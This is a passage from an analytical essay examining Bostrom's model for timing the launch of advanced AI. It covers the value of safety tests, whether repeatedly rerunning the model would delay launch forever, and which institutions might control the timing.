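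Bostrom says the gains are small because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. This is partly because his model runs each new test only after the system has become safer. In the first scenario, the tests take place after about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years, 6 years and 17 years (calculated), so information becomes scarce just as progress slows and the decision whether to continue becomes harder. A real laboratory could repeat a test without first making the system safer. Tests might also guide the research itself, a benefit the model leaves out.

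The tests may be less informative than in the model, which treats each result as independent of the previous ones. Under that assumption, a system with a starting risk of 99% passes the first two tests only 8% of the time. But if the tests share a blind spot, a system that passes the first could pass the second for the same reason, and the chance of passing both would be up to 21% (calculated). Repeated passes would then be much weaker evidence of safety than the planner thinks.

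Testing also has no value if nobody acts on the results. Bostrom stresses that decision-makers must be willing and able to let deployment depend on them. Work that doesn't use his assumptions also gives some support for flexible rules. Gan cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

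### Whether the wait would ever end

If people keep reapplying the rule, they might postpone the launch for ever. One commenter raised this objection with Bostrom, using an example in which the model's optimal delay is three years today. A year later, the people then alive would still have an average of 40 years left, so the optimal delay would again be three years.

The example overlooks the safety work done in the meantime. If a planner reruns the basic model after s years, the initial risk is no longer p0 but p0·e^(−γs), and the remaining delay is

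(1/γ)·ln[p0·e^(−γs)/p*] = t* − s

Each year of waiting shortens the remaining delay by exactly one year. With a hazard of 0.1%, progress of 10% and an initial risk of 20%, the first run gives a delay of 30 years. After ten years the risk has fallen to 7.4%, and a new run gives 20 years. Bostrom's life-years formula behaves the same way. For a 50% risk and 10% progress, it gives 9.4 years now and 8.4 years after the first year (calculated).

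The objection does succeed against his version with diminishing returns. In that version, the optimal delay for a 50% risk and 10% progress is 8.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 20.6%. But in the same table, the optimal delay for a starting risk of 20% is 1.1 years, so a planner who reran the model on launch day would postpone for at least another year. Further reruns would add shorter and shorter delays that never reach zero, because each run leaves out the years that people have already lived.

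Planners could also postpone for ever if they never revised their forecast of progress. Suppose they expect the risk to fall by 10% a year, but each year they find that it is still 20%. If they keep the same forecast, every run of the model gives another 30 years of delay. If they revise it, launching eventually becomes the better choice in the model, because at a hazard of 0.1% waiting is no longer worthwhile once expected progress falls below 0.4% a year (calculated). That launch would still have a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, so planners would first need to ask whether research had stopped for good or might still produce a breakthrough.

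Bostrom describes two human causes of endless delay. People may give today's downsides far more weight than tomorrow's, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or power may always belong to people who are neither very old nor very sick, so each new group prefers to wait. At 20% risk and 10% progress, lowering the death rate in his formula from 2.5% to 0.5% lengthens the delay from 8 months to about 16 years (calculated). That delay is still finite, but it would be endless if the people in charge always had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds.

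He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The kind of agreement Lifland wants could create such a body. If the agreement stated the acceptable risk in advance, each new set of officials would find it harder to postpone the launch, though they would still control the estimate of the current risk.
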